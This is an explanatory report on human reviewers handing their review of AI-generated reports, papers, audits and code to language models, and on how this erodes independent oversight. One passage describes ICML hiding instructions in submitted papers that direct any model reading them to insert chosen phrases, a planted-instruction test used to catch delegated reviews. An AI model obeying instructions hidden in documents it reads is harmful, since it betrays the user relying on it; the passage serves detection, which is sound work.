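# When Human Reviewers Hand Their Review to the AI They Are Checking

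## What a second reviewer is for, and how delegation removes one

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. Much AI regulation depends on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. The risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, includes defining and documenting an organisation's human oversight. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, calls human review a "load-bearing premise" of current AI governance.

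The output under review is text, such as business reports, computer code, legal briefs and reviews of scientific papers. It comes from large language models (LLMs), including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are AI systems that learn to write fluently by training on very large collections of text. A user enters text and the model returns an answer, which reads smoothly whether or not it is correct. The same model can write a report and then list the faults in it.

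Long before LLMs, organisations used a two-party check to catch errors: work counts as checked only when someone other than its producer has judged it. Journals, audit firms and software teams rely on versions of this check. People are poor at finding their own mistakes because the assumption that caused a mistake also makes the result look right on a second reading. A colleague will also miss some mistakes, but may not miss the same ones. Delegation here means that the reviewer uses a model to form the judgement they were asked to make.

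### The analyst's report

Suppose an analyst has to advise her company on whether to buy a supplier. She gives a model the supplier's accounts and asks it to draft a report. The draft counts a one-off sale of land as ordinary revenue, so the supplier seems to be growing when it is not. She reads the draft, tidies it and passes it to a second reviewer, as company policy requires. He has one afternoon to review forty pages, so he pastes the report into the same model and asks it to list any problems. It lists six, including an undefined abbreviation, a chart without a source and a recommendation that comes too late, but not the land sale. The analyst fixes the six problems, the reviewer signs, and the director deciding on the purchase sees two names on the cover of a report that still contains the error.

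The director has one model's reading of the accounts, the same model's review of its own text, whatever the analyst noticed when she went through the draft, and the reviewer's signature. The director believes that two people have judged the report and that the reviewer came to it without the analyst's assumptions. The model might have caught the land sale on the second attempt, since models do sometimes find errors in their own text. But the director is counting the reviewer's name as separate evidence, and how separate it is depends on what the reviewer did that afternoon, which isn't recorded in the report.

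Auditing rules set out what such a signature ought to mean. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the US audit regulator's standard for a second look at an audit, the reviewer and anyone assisting the reviewer must be independent of the company and should not make decisions for the audit team or take on any of its responsibilities. For government audits, the US Government Accountability Office's *Engagement Quality Reviews* similarly bars members of the audit team from serving as the reviewer or as the reviewer's assistants, and calls for reviewers to have the competence, time and authority for the job. These rules were written for people, but a model that drafted part of an audit and then helped the reviewer would be filling two roles that the rules keep separate.

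The PCAOB explains that the reviewer may approve only if, after reviewing with due professional care, he or she is not aware of a significant deficiency. Someone who never opened the file would also be unaware of any deficiency, so the approval is informative only if the reviewer actually did the review.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. According to the paper, review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or when the output is fluent enough. Delegation is harder to spot than ordinary rubber-stamping because a reviewer who rubber-stamps leaves no comments, while the reviewer in the example sent six sensible ones.

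A New York lawsuit against the airline Avianca involved some of the same failures, divided between two lawyers. Steven Schwartz did his research with ChatGPT and wrote a filing that cited court decisions which did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. According to Judge Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), LoDuca read none of the cited decisions; he checked the text for "flow" and grammar, and trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it said yes. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. One implied that it was before the lawyers had vouched for the decisions in court, and a later one said it was after the judge had demanded an explanation. Nothing in the ruling suggests that LoDuca consulted a model, so he failed to review the citations rather than delegating that review to AI. The airline's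 lawyers, and then the court, discovered the problem when they searched for the decisions and could not find them.

### Where judgement passes to the model

Reviewers rely on models to very different degrees. In the lightest use, the reviewer writes a complete review and asks the model to improve the wording. A reviewer may also ask for help understanding the work, such as an unfamiliar accounting term or what others have written on the subject. Some reviewers ask the model to identify the report's weaknesses. In the heaviest use, the model writes the whole review and the reviewer submits it.

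For its 2026 meeting, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, let reviewers with permission to use LLMs use them only for polishing and for help with understanding. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rules, which forbade "delegation of judgement and critique". That covered asking a model for strengths and weaknesses, key points, an outline, questions to the authors or the full review. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) adds that the organisers also excluded summaries, because summarising goes against the aim of keeping human assessment in the process.

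So judgement seems to pass to the model when the reviewer asks it for criticisms, because finding problems is most of a reviewer's job. A reasonable objection is that a review remains the reviewer's own as long as the reviewer can defend every claim in it, wherever the claims came from. Some of the ICML participants whom Kim and colleagues surveyed held this view, while others insisted that the analysis must start with the reviewer. The case of the analyst's report supports the stricter view. Her reviewer could have defended all six of his points, and checking them protects her from false criticism, but it would not have revealed the land sale, which was not on the list.

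It also matters whether the reviewer forms a view before consulting the model. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of the machine. The model serves as an additional reader if the reviewer writes down his own objections before asking it for more, but it at least partly replaces him if he asks first. One respondent in the ICML survey conceded having perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

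The lighter uses also carry some risk. If the reviewer asks the model to explain the supplier's revenue, and the model explains it the way the draft does, he absorbs the mistake before he has criticised anything. Some uses also fall between the degrees. Kim and colleagues list several that the ICML rules did not address, including checking technical correctness and expanding notes into full text. Expansion can turn three words of a reviewer's notes into a paragraph of claims he never made, even though it looks like polishing.

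### Who wrote the work, and who else asks the model

What delegation destroys depends on who produced the work and on how many reviewers turn to the same model.

The analyst's report is an example of same-model review, in which the model that wrote a text also judges it. This is the most worrying case, because whatever led the model to treat the land sale as revenue may also lead it to accept that treatment on rereading.

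If the reviewer had pasted the report into a different model, the result would have been cross-model review, whose value depends on how different the two models are. Ghanem treats this difference as a matter of degree. Two systems can share training data, an ancestor model, a training procedure and vendor, the software and instructions around the model, a method of checking, or the standard they check against. Switching vendors changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestor model, but it typically leaves much of the training data in common because vendors draw on the same public text.

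In *Noland v. Land* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, a lawyer used a rough form of cross-model checking. He told the court that he had written drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and then run the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated, and the court ordered him to pay $10,000. He had relied on several AI products instead of looking up the cases, which would have exposed the fabrications. He was checking his own work, so the case did not involve a second human reviewer. It also doesn't show how well one model reviews another, because the ruling does not record what he asked the other platforms or what they answered.

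Peer review often has a different structure. People wrote all or most of the paper, and several reviewers read it, some of whom may consult the same model. The reviewers can still be independent of the author, but those who use the same model are less independent of each other. An editor who collects three reviews may therefore get something closer to one independent reading than three.

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how far reviews of the same paper repeat each other, using an LLM to extract each criticism and match it with those in the other reviews. The measure, critique overlap, is the number of problems that two reviews share, divided by the number in the review that lists fewer. In the 2026 and 2027 rounds of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, overlap was 4.5 percentage points higher between two reviews that a text detector had flagged as LLM-written or LLM-edited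 than between two unflagged reviews of the same paper. This does not establish that LLM use caused the difference. The flags also don't identify the model, so nobody knows how many of these reviewers used the same one.

Evidence from peer review therefore applies only partly to the analyst's report. It can show that reviewers delegate and that their reviews become more alike, but showing that a model overlooks mistakes it made as a writer would require knowing which model, if any, wrote the paper. The two situations are also starting to overlap, because researchers now use LLMs to write papers. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two 2025 conferences contained at least two references that a model had probably invented and that reviewers had let through.

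### What makes a reviewer independent

Engineers have long defined independence by organisation. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. The reviewer in the example could pass such a test, because he did not work on the report, may answer to another manager, and gains nothing if the purchase goes ahead. Ghanem points out that two organisations can be independent in all three respects and still share blind spots because they license the same model. He concludes that independence is a property of a reviewer and an author together, so the same person can be independent of one author and not of another.

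*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of independence for models that review the work of models. The table applies them to the analyst's report.

| Kind | The reviewing model is independent if | The analyst's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | it has no access to the conversation that produced the text | Yes, if the reviewer opened a new conversation |
| Timing | it reviews once, with no memory of earlier rounds | Yes |
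| Hierarchy | it does not work as a subordinate of the model that wrote the text | Yes |
| Model | it is a different model, typically from another developer | No |

In Song's notation, context independence means that the reviewer's findings should follow P(findings | artifact) and not P(findings | artifact, G), where the artifact is the text under review and G is the record of the conversation that produced it. The findings should depend on the report alone, not on the exchange in which the analyst and the model settled how to treat the land sale. Song treats whether the reviewer sees the original request as a separate matter. A reviewer who has the request can check that the report answers it, but otherwise must judge the report on its own merits.

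By this count the analyst's report fails only on the model, but changing the model may not be enough. Song cautions that a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. His scheme also covers only models. When a person reads the model's answer and then signs, it matters just as much whether they had reached a view before reading it, and the director has no way to see that.

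### Undisclosed delegation and open AI review

An organisation can also run a model over every report and disclose it, so that readers can discount the automated review. If the cover of the analyst's report had said that the model that drafted it had also checked it, the director could have asked someone to go through the accounts. When the delegation is undisclosed, the same six comments appear under a person's name, and the director gives them the weight of a person's judgement. The label has to be specific, because "AI-assisted" could mean a corrected comma or an entire review.

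Holding reviewers responsible for the text they submit does not make up for the loss of a second reviewer. ICML held its reviewers fully responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used. Such a rule establishes who is responsible for a false statement in a review, but it is less effective against problems that the review never mentions.

Openly declared AI review already exists in scientific publishing. AAAI, a large AI conference, ran a pilot for its 2026 meeting. Kim and colleagues asked ICML participants whether ICML should try clearly labelled, fully automated reviews alongside human ones. Of 1,457 respondents, 53.9% supported some form of pilot, 29.9% opposed it and the rest were unsure. Most supporters preferred a version that authors could opt into.

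## How often peer reviewers hand the work to a model

Reviewers' undisclosed use of AI is harder to count than the AI reviews a conference runs openly, as AAAI did. Researchers estimate it by analyzing the wording of reviews, hiding traps in papers, or asking reviewers, and their figures for machine-learning conferences range from about 1% to more than half. Much of that range arises because some studies count sentences while others count reviews or reviewers, and because "use" can mean anything from having a model reword a phrase to having it write the whole review.

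### Estimates from the wording of reviews

Liang and colleagues made one of the first large-scale estimates of LLM use in peer reviews in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024). According to Kim and colleagues, the study found that LLMs could have substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of review text at several computer science conferences. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) gives the 2024 study's figure for ICLR 2024 as 10.6% of sentences.

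*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the method, which starts from two collections of reviews, one written by people before ChatGPT and one generated by a model. It then estimates what mixture of the two would produce the wording of the newer reviews. This gives a share for the whole collection but does not classify individual reviews. A figure of 10% could mean that one reviewer in ten submitted pure model output, or that far more reviewers had a model rewrite a few sentences.

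The best-known recent figure comes from classifying individual reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran a text detector over the reviews for ICLR 2026, after authors complained about reviews that looked machine-written and a researcher offered a bounty for the analysis. The detector classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) reused the labels in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* and put the total at 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers.

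Pangram sells the detector, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. As a control, however, Emi ran the same detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. It classed none as fully AI-generated, about 1 in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited. If those rates still hold, false positives on unaided writing cannot account for 15,899 reviews.

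The control could not test mixed writing, because in 2022 nobody was asking ChatGPT to turn rough notes into a review. Kim and colleagues cite a trial of five detectors, which often labelled human-written reviews as LLM-written when an LLM had only polished them. Some of the 21% may therefore be reviewers' own judgements, reworded by a model. The count also misses reviewers who asked a model for a list of weaknesses and then wrote them up themselves.

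Emi argues that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as word the reviews. Reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores, and a model that only reworded a reviewer's opinion should not have changed the score. This evidence is suggestive, but reviewers who rely on a model may already be more lenient or less confident in their judgement.

ICLR (2026) allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it. The organisers ran two detectors over all the reviews and told the area chairs, who manage the reviewers and recommend decisions, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Their retrospective does not include the share of reviews flagged, which would have been a useful comparison with Pangram's.

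Shen and Wang trained a separate detector on ICLR reviews from 2021 and on imitations written by a single model, DeepSeek, then applied it to the reviews of about 500 papers from each later year. It flagged almost no reviews for 2022 and 2023, 7.3% for 2024 and 20.0% for 2025. The 2025 figure is very close to Pangram's, but Pangram's covers the following year's conference, so neither result confirms the other. AI use may have levelled off between the two years, or the detectors may use different thresholds. Shen and Wang caution that they don't know how well a detector trained on DeepSeek's prose recognises text from ChatGPT or Gemini.

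For the rounds since then, the organisers have published less about reviews than about papers. In a post on its 2027 submission rules, ICLR called reviewers' delegation to AI a challenge closely related to the large number of machine-written papers, and promised a separate post on it. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, reported that 273 of the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers (28.2%) received the maximum score from Pangram, an AI-text detector. This means Pangram found AI-generated text in every passage, but not that a model wrote every word. The figure doesn't measure reviewers' use of AI, but having AI-generated text in so many papers makes same-model review more likely.

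### Journals and other fields

Machine-learning researchers were early users of LLMs, so reviewers at their conferences may use them more than reviewers elsewhere. Liang and colleagues found no significant evidence of ChatGPT use in reviews for the Nature family of journals. Shen and Wang think this is because the data stopped before 2024. In their own sample from *Nature Communications*, which publishes across the sciences, the detector flagged 1.7% of reviews in 2024 and 12.3% in 2025, with the steepest rise between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. The 2025 figure comes from 50 flagged reviews out of 406, so from sampling error alone, the share flagged could range from about 9% to 16%.

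Shen and Wang also cite a news report in *Nature* on a survey of 1,600 academics, more than half of whom had used AI tools while reviewing. The question covers any use on any occasion, so that figure is probably well above the share of reviews that a model wrote.

PREreview is a platform where people post reviews of preprints (papers that researchers share before journal publication). Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, reports that its staff sometimes find reviews that seem AI-written but don't declare AI use, and that some reviewers declare their use properly but publish many reviews in quick succession. Sansing doesn't say how often either happens. None of the figures above covers the panels that judge grant applications.

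### What ICML reviewers admitted

A detector can't show what a reviewer asked the model to do, so Kim and colleagues asked the reviewers in an anonymous survey in July 2026, about two months after the ICML decisions. Of the 1,486 valid responses, 1,311 came from reviewers, roughly 7% of everyone who reviewed.

Some reviewers worked under what ICML called its permissive policy, which barred them from delegating judgement and critique to LLMs. The others were banned from using LLMs at all, except those built into tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Apart from some late recruits, everyone under the ban had either preferred it or said they would accept either policy.

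About half of the reviewers (50.5%) said they had used an LLM. Under the ban, 165 of 732 (22.5%) said they had. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had, and 155 of 425 reviewers (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade.

The two policies prohibited different uses, so these figures don't show more misconduct under the permissive one. Asking ChatGPT to fix one sentence violated the ban, whereas reviewers under the permissive policy broke the rules only if they asked for something like criticism or a draft. The 36.5% is therefore the closer of the two figures to a rate of delegation. The table shows which prohibited uses those reviewers reported; they could select several.

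| Use | Status under the permissive policy | Share of permissive-policy reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | Forbidden | 24.2% |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | Forbidden | 16.2% |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | Forbidden | 14.8% |
| Checking technical correctness | Not addressed | 40.7% |
| Expanding notes into full text | Not addressed | 22.8% |
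| Understanding, evaluating or answering the authors' replies | Not addressed | 15.3% |
| Combining the views of several reviews | Not addressed | 4.5% |

The largest entry is the hardest to classify. A reviewer who asks a model whether a proof holds and accepts the answer has let the model decide part of the verdict. Counting such checks as delegation would make the rate at least 40.7%. But some of these reviewers may have worked through the proof first and used the model as a second check. The survey did not ask about the order, so its results don't show which reviewers had objections of their own before using the model.

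Permitted uses were more common. Of the reviewers who used an LLM under either policy, 73.8% used it to edit or polish their text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to review related work. Most (83.7%) said they checked the output "very" or "extremely" carefully. Such checking would not have found the land sale in the analyst's report.

The survey also gives some idea of how often reviewers consult the same model, which detector flags cannot show. ChatGPT made up 53.1% of the tools reviewers named, Claude 22.6% and Gemini 15.3%. If each reviewer who used an LLM had used only one product, in those proportions, two of them reviewing the same paper would have picked the same product a little over a third of the time.

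### Why they did it

Kim and colleagues asked LLM users whether any of their use might have been inappropriate, and analysed 527 written answers. Respondents who conceded that some use might have been inappropriate often blamed the amount of reviewing, lack of time, and uncertainty about what help was acceptable. Some described "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load".

Reviewers have a heavy workload. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, and its main-track reviewers wrote about five reviews each. Many had to serve because ICML required qualified authors to review. The wording of reviews also suggests time pressure. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports that reviewers were more likely to submit generated text when they filed at the last minute. The same reviewers replied to authors less often.

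Time pressure is probably only part of the explanation. Of the LLM users in the ICML survey, 76.3% said the model had saved them time, and 76.2% said it had improved their reviews. A reviewer who believes a model improves his reviews would use one even with a lighter workload. These are self-assessments, so they don't show whether the reviews did improve.

Reviewers under the permissive policy could plausibly blame unclear limits, because the policy didn't address several common uses. That excuse is much weaker under the ban, where the rule was simple, although some reviewers may have lost track of which policy applied to them. In the survey, 9.7% of reviewers were unsure.

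Among 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used an LLM, 61.7% cited the policy. Fewer wanted to keep judgement and responsibility for themselves (22.2%) or distrusted the model's ability to do the work (21.5%).

### Area chairs

Area chairs also write a summary of each paper's reviews, called a meta-review. ICML gave them no specific guidance on LLMs, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey (46.9%) had used one for this work. Of the 72 who described what they did, 47.2% had used the model to polish their writing and 45.8% to combine different reviewers' views. Fewer used it to understand papers (16.7%), to identify strengths and weaknesses (8.3%, or six people) or to draft parts of the meta-review (5.6%, or four people).

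Combining reviews gives an area chair a chance to notice that three of them make the same generic points. An area chair who reads only the model's synthesis may miss this, and if the reviewers used the same model, it has shaped both the reviews and the summary of them.

### Three measures of the same ban

The ICML reviewers who were banned from using a model are an unusually informative group because three different methods were used to study them in the same year. The results differ by a factor of about thirty. None of the methods distinguishes reviewers who had a model write their review from those who only used one to polish it, since the ban covered both.

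| Method | Result under the ban | What it counts | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden-instruction test | About 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews | Reviews containing phrases that the hidden text told a model to include | Edited output, models that ignored the instruction, reviewers who worked around it |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of 732 reviewers | Reviewers who admitted any LLM use | Those who stayed silent or concealed their use, and those whom ICML had already caught |
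| Pangram's detector | 47.8% of sampled reviews | Reviews not classed as human-written, including polished ones | A model's criticisms in the reviewer's own words |

ICML hid text in each paper that told a model to use two randomly chosen phrases. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, a firm minimum for the number of reviews handed to a model. The organisers put the chance of even one false alarm among all the reviews from people barred from using a model at about 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every case.

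The 1.5% minimum is also very low. In advance trials, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, so correcting for the times they didn't raises the figure only to about 1.9%. Most of the missed cases must come from reviewers who rewrote the output, never gave the model the file, or knew about the test, which was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the test may catch only some of the most careless copying. Under the permissive policy, it flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews, although nine in ten of the reviewers surveyed under that policy said they had used an LLM.

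The survey can pick up lighter and better-hidden use, but only if people admit to it. It also excluded everyone ICML had found breaking the ban. Kim and colleagues describe this group as 1–2% of all reviewers, but the organisers counted 506 people, which is closer to 3% of all reviewers and about 4.5% of those under the ban. If they had all taken part and admitted it, the 22.5% figure would have been about 26%.

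Reviewers who did not know or did not state their policy matter more. The survey's totals imply that about 70% of them had used an LLM. Some had probably forgotten their policy, but Kim and colleagues suspect that others were reluctant to state it. If this whole group was under the ban, and the excluded reviewers are added back, the share rises to about a third. Winners of ICML's top award for reviewing were also overrepresented in the survey. Reweighting for that barely changes the result, giving 23.3%, but it can't correct for people who ignored the survey because they had something to hide.

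That still leaves a gap between a third of reviewers and nearly half of reviews. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through a Pangram classifier that labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It labeled only 59.0% of reviews as human-written even among reviewers who had asked for the ban, and 47.4% among those who would have accepted either policy and ended up under the ban.

One explanation is that the detector overestimates AI use. The ban permitted grammar checkers, and some now rewrite whole sentences, which could make a review look mixed. Pangram's control on 2022 reviews does little to rule this out, because grammar checkers have changed since then and Emi tested a different classifier.

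Comparison with the permissive group suggests that reviewers under the ban also under-reported their use of models. In the permissive group, 91.5% of reviewers admitted using a model, while the detector classed 63–71% of reviews as AI-generated or mixed. The detector would be expected to find less use than reviewers admit, because asking a model to explain a paper leaves no trace in the review. Under the ban, however, it found about twice as much use as reviewers admitted. Grammar checkers were available to both groups, so they don't readily explain the reversal. Reviewers who broke the ban had an obvious reason not to admit it, because the conference had just punished others for breaking it.

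## Auditors, software reviewers and paid raters who ask a model

Conference organisers can study their reviewers closely because they hold every paper and every review. Audit firms and most software companies keep such records private. Outsiders learn how review works there from employee surveys, public code repositories, press reports of failures, and the occasional company that shares its data with researchers.

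### Where a model can enter an audit

A company's finance staff prepare its accounts. An outside firm, the auditor, then checks the accounts against invoices, contracts and bank records and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Before the firm issues that opinion, a quality reviewer, usually a partner who did not work on the audit, goes over the team's main judgements.

The people who prepare, audit and review a company's accounts can all use a model. At the supplier in the earlier example, someone in finance might ask a model how to classify the land sale. An auditor might have a model read the sales records and draft a note on revenue. The quality reviewer might then ask a model to summarise the audit file and point out weak spots. If all three use the same model, it has contributed to the accounts, the audit and the review of the audit, possibly without any of them knowing that the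 others used it.

The quality reviewer is probably the easiest to replace in this way. A mismatch between an invoice and a ledger can still force auditors back to the evidence. The quality reviewer works mainly from the audit team's documents and conversations with them, so a model's summary can replace most of the reading.

### Concealed use at work

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which asked those with jobs how they used AI at work. Almost half of the employees who used it admitted to breaking their employer's policies, for example by uploading company information to a public tool. Over half (57%) had hidden their use, by not mentioning it or by presenting AI-generated content as their own.

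These totals include people who answered "rarely". About four in ten reported each form of concealment at least sometimes. On a question closer to the reviewer's job, 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 42% said they had done so at least sometimes. About half said they regularly used AI to get work done instead of involving colleagues or supervisors. An employee who does that with a draft loses a second reader before formal review begins.

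Rule-breaking was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%) and least common where it had no policy (33%). Part of that gap is unavoidable because workers can't break a policy their employer doesn't have.

The survey is a weak guide to audit firms. Its respondents worked in all kinds of jobs, and its questions covered any use of AI at work, not just reviewing. Auditors handle confidential client data under strict rules, which could make them more careful than other employees or only more discreet about using AI. The answers are also getting old, since the fieldwork ran between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). KPMG, itself an audit firm, helped fund the survey, though the university team ran it independently.

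### The Deloitte refund

One of the best-known AI failures at a large accounting firm came from its consulting work. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would repay part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government. The report examined a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited academic work that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

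The disclosure covered the writing of the report, so it does not show whether anyone at Deloitte used a model to review it. A reviewer who looked up the references would have found the problem, as the airline's lawyers did in the Avianca case. A reviewer who skipped the references, or asked a model whether the report looked sound, could have missed it. The published errors are therefore evidence that the check failed, but not that anyone delegated it to a model.

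### KPMG's open experiment

Earlier in 2026, KPMG openly tried giving much of an audit to AI. The trial, called Project Exponential, involved a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London. According to Umesh (2026), *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*, more than 100 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) worked on every phase of the audit. They gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. A conventional team audited the same company in parallel.

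In the AI audit, people set the agents' objectives, supplied information about the company and its previous audits, and reviewed the work. Staff also had to sign off on the agents' results (Kobie, 2026, *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*). KPMG did not rely on the experiment to approve the client's accounts (Daily Pioneer, *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*), so the company's investors still had the ordinary audit.

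In *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026), Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, says the AI audit matched the normal one "in most cases". She also says AI can test every transaction, where auditors previously took a sample. That would help in the supplier example, because a sample might miss the land sale, but someone would still have to recognise that the sale was not ordinary revenue.

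An auditor also had to step in at least once, when an agent could not match regulations with the company's documents. The favourable comparison is KPMG's own, and agreement between the two audits is weaker evidence than it seems. The agents received information from previous audits, so a mistake in last year's file could have misled both teams.

For a reader of the audit, the main advantage over undisclosed delegation is that the system keeps a record. Burnet told the *Financial Times* that it logs every interaction with a timestamp, down to individual characters. An inspector could use the log to see which conclusions came from an agent and what a person did with them. The log would not capture a question that a reviewer asked a chatbot outside the system.

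KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, although Burnet cautioned that few companies have clean enough data for AI on this scale. PwC has run similar tests. The UK audit regulator published guidance on these tools in March 2026 and holds auditors accountable for explaining and verifying what the tools produce. In November, KPMG (2026) launched a platform in the United States on which auditors direct and review agents' work. The quality of that review will matter more as agents do more of the audit, but the trial reports don't describe how staff did their checking.

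### Pull requests without a human reviewer

Software teams leave a better public record. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it takes effect. Reviewers comment on it, ask for revisions and approve or reject it. If they approve it, someone merges it into the shared code. AI agents can now write the change and open the pull request themselves, and other agents can review it.

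Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found that 84% had either no recorded review or reviews only by agents. The table breaks this figure down and adds a comparison from projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests.

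| Pull requests | No recorded review | Agents only | People and agents | People only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-written, all popular projects | 61.4% | 22.7% | 12.0% | 3.9% |
| Agent-written, projects with both kinds | 28.9% | 41.0% | 24.4% | 5.7% |
| Human-written, projects with both kinds | 34.5% | 34.7% | 14.3% | 16.5% |

A project's maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without writing anything, so the missing reviews don't necessarily mean that nobody looked. Duma and colleagues could not distinguish such cases from real neglect, and they warn against treating their results as proof that human oversight has declined.

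The comparison also makes the 84% look less like a consequence of AI authorship. In projects with both kinds of pull request, the equivalent figure was 69.9% for agent-written changes and 69.2% for human-written ones. People took part about equally often, but they were much less likely to review an agent's work without other agents involved. About a quarter of their comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

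Some of the participation recorded in the table was therefore not review in any useful sense. A person counts as having taken part after telling an agent to rerun a test or writing only "lgtm", programmers' shorthand for "looks good to me". The study would also have counted a human review if a reviewer had pasted the change into a chatbot and posted the answer from a personal account. Repository records can show that an agent openly replaced a person, but they are a poor way to detect delegation by someone who still appears to be reviewing.

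### What happened when one company doubled its output

The GitHub data compare different projects, whereas *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

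The company reached the target after ten months. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a substantive review, which He and colleagues define as one that includes a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at around half.

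Despite these percentages, reviewers did roughly as much careful reviewing as before, judging by the crude measure of how many pull requests they commented on. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month both before and after, while the number they approved without comment doubled as the amount of code grew. AI-written changes even attracted about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same developer, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

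It is harder to say what the company lost. Reverts, which undo a merged change, did not become a larger share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Neither measure would detect a security flaw that nobody had noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

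This substitution was mostly open. The company could see that bots were reviewing code, and late in the study it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. But openness doesn't make the reviewer independent. Most developers were writing with Anthropic's Claude Code by then, so a review bot built on the same Claude model would have been same-model review.

### What software reviewers ask for

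Surveys can capture private AI use that repository records miss. In July and August 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviewed 24 others for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The company encouraged experiments with AI, so respondents had little reason to hide their use. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to review code, and most of these used it at least half the time.

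Respondents could select several uses. The most common was understanding the change, which 79% reported. 46% had AI generate comments and then chose which to post, and 39% edited AI-generated comments before posting them. 23% let a tool post its comments automatically, and 13% posted AI-generated comments by hand without changing them.

That last group is most like the reviewer in the analyst's example, because a person submits the comments unchanged. But some of these developers may have read the code first and agreed with every comment, so the 13% is not a delegation rate. Much of the ordinary reviewing at this company would count as delegation under ICML's stricter standard.

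When asked about problems with AI review, 54% of the developers said that it missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% often worried that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on it. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews. Both views can be right if the model catches small errors but misses larger ones.

Workload explains part of the reliance. More than half of respondents (56%) said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began helping to write code, while 22% said it had become easier. About a third said that, at least half the time, they failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests). Developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, and if anything slightly more, perhaps because those with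 the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

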